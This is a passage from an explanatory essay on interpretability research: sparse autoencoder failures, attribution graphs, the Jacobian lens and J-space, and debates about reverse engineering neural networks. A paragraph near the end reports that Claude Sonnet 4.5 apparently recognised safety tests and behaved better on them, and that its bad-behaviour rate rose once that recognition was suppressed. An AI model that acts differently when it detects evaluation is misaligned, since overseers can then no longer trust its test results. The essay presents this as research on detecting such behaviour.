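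Their argument is strong against any short explanation meant to predict everything a model does, but weaker against a short explanation of a single procedure. A paragraph can explain minimax, although nobody could use it to predict Deep Blue's next move without an enormous calculation. Similarly, explaining how a language model retrieves a fact does not require listing every fact it has memorised.

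### When sparse dictionaries fail

A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not contain the features the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries for the same part of a language model, changing only the random starting weights. Two large dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that dictionaries can function similarly without containing the same features. Researchers are left with several descriptions of the same activations, much as Méloux and colleagues found many mappings for XOR.

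Pressure to use few features can also distort them. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for knights and another for knights on strong outposts. For a knight on an outpost, it can use fewer features by activating only the outpost feature, with the information "knight" included in that feature's direction. The general knight feature then does not activate for those knights, so anyone using it to find knights would miss them. Researchers call this absorption, and it is another possible reason for low recall in Leela.

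Researchers choose how many features can be active at once, and Lin and colleagues allowed 30. *Sparse but Wrong*, one of several critical studies cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), reports that choosing the wrong number leads to the wrong features.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted judging them mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nobody could say how much a slightly lower error mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models forget particular knowledge also went badly. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

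Learned dictionaries are nevertheless better than arbitrary ones for at least some purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a dictionary of 131,072 learned features with a random one of the same size on matching equivalent terms. On three biomedical tests, the learned dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first and 0.5 that it always comes second. The comparison was imperfect because 11 per cent of the random features were never active in the sample used to set them up. The result also doesn't show that the model itself uses the learned features.

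Nanda and colleagues similarly recommend dictionaries for discovering things nobody thought to look for. They think it is better to collect examples of a concept and study it directly when researchers can already name it.

### How far this reaches in language models

Lin and colleagues adapted their diagrams from attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's next word and how they influenced one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

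This swaps one intermediate result for another, as the tests for carries in addition did, and is good evidence that the model reached the answer in two steps. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

A more recent method looks for a particular part of a model's activity rather than trying to explain all of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to search for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens is named after the table of numbers that describes how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. It measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output,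 averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Unlike the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, it accounts for the average effect of the later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory about the small part of brain activity that people can report and use for deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this activity with automatic processes, such as adjusting a reader's posture. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary is only partly independent, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers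 while the report was still changing, partly in response to them.

The lens can locate concepts in a network without a list of them in advance. But it is likely to favour concepts that correspond to words and have a fairly constant effect across contexts. It might never show a feature such as "defended by a rook along this rank", even though a chess-playing model could depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the processing takes place outside the J-space, so even a perfect reading of the J-space would fall far short of fully reverse engineering the network.

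### Is full reverse engineering attainable?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the best-known optimists, hoped in an April 2025 essay for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that this is less than full reverse engineering, because an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that fully understanding how networks work is still worth pursuing and that the field has made real progress towards it. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and had found that the models used compact subnetworks for simple tasks, which people could follow. Building a network that is easier to read avoids much of the difficulty, but it does not explain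 the networks that people already use. Nanda and colleagues also see no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself is mistaken. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without adding up the contributions of neurons. They also cite a long record of disappointments. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but its pictures barely changed after researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random ones. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

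These failures justify suspicion of new methods, but they do not show that every attempt must fail. Researchers found some of them using the same controls that they now apply to probes and dictionaries. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which also involves looking inside the network. Researchers identify patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This resembles the steering that Sandmann and colleagues applied to Leela. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, and the article's examples of its success come from his own research.

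Nanda and colleagues take a position between these two. Complete reverse engineering is no longer their main aim, though they do not rule out that others will achieve it. Their chief example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition, then subtracted it from the activations. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse dictionaries did no better than this simple method, which did not require knowing how the model recognised tests.

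The example shows that a partial finding can be useful, but not that it is correct. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention removed the model's recognition of the test or only changed its behaviour as a side effect. Sutter and colleagues' false carry raised a similar problem.

Nanda also suggested, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help a great deal when combined with other methods. If all the concepts were equally common, this would still miss about one occurrence in five. This level of detection may be good enough for monitoring a model's usual behaviour, but Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about unusual cases also applies.

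Some researchers fear that the practical approach will displace basic science. One reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods for understanding a model now have to compete with simpler methods that only change its behaviour, so the research that survives may not be the research that explains most. Nanda and colleagues had already addressed part of this worry by counting a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a practical result. By that standard, even the partial account of the Sokoban network was a success, because its prediction about larger boards was correct.
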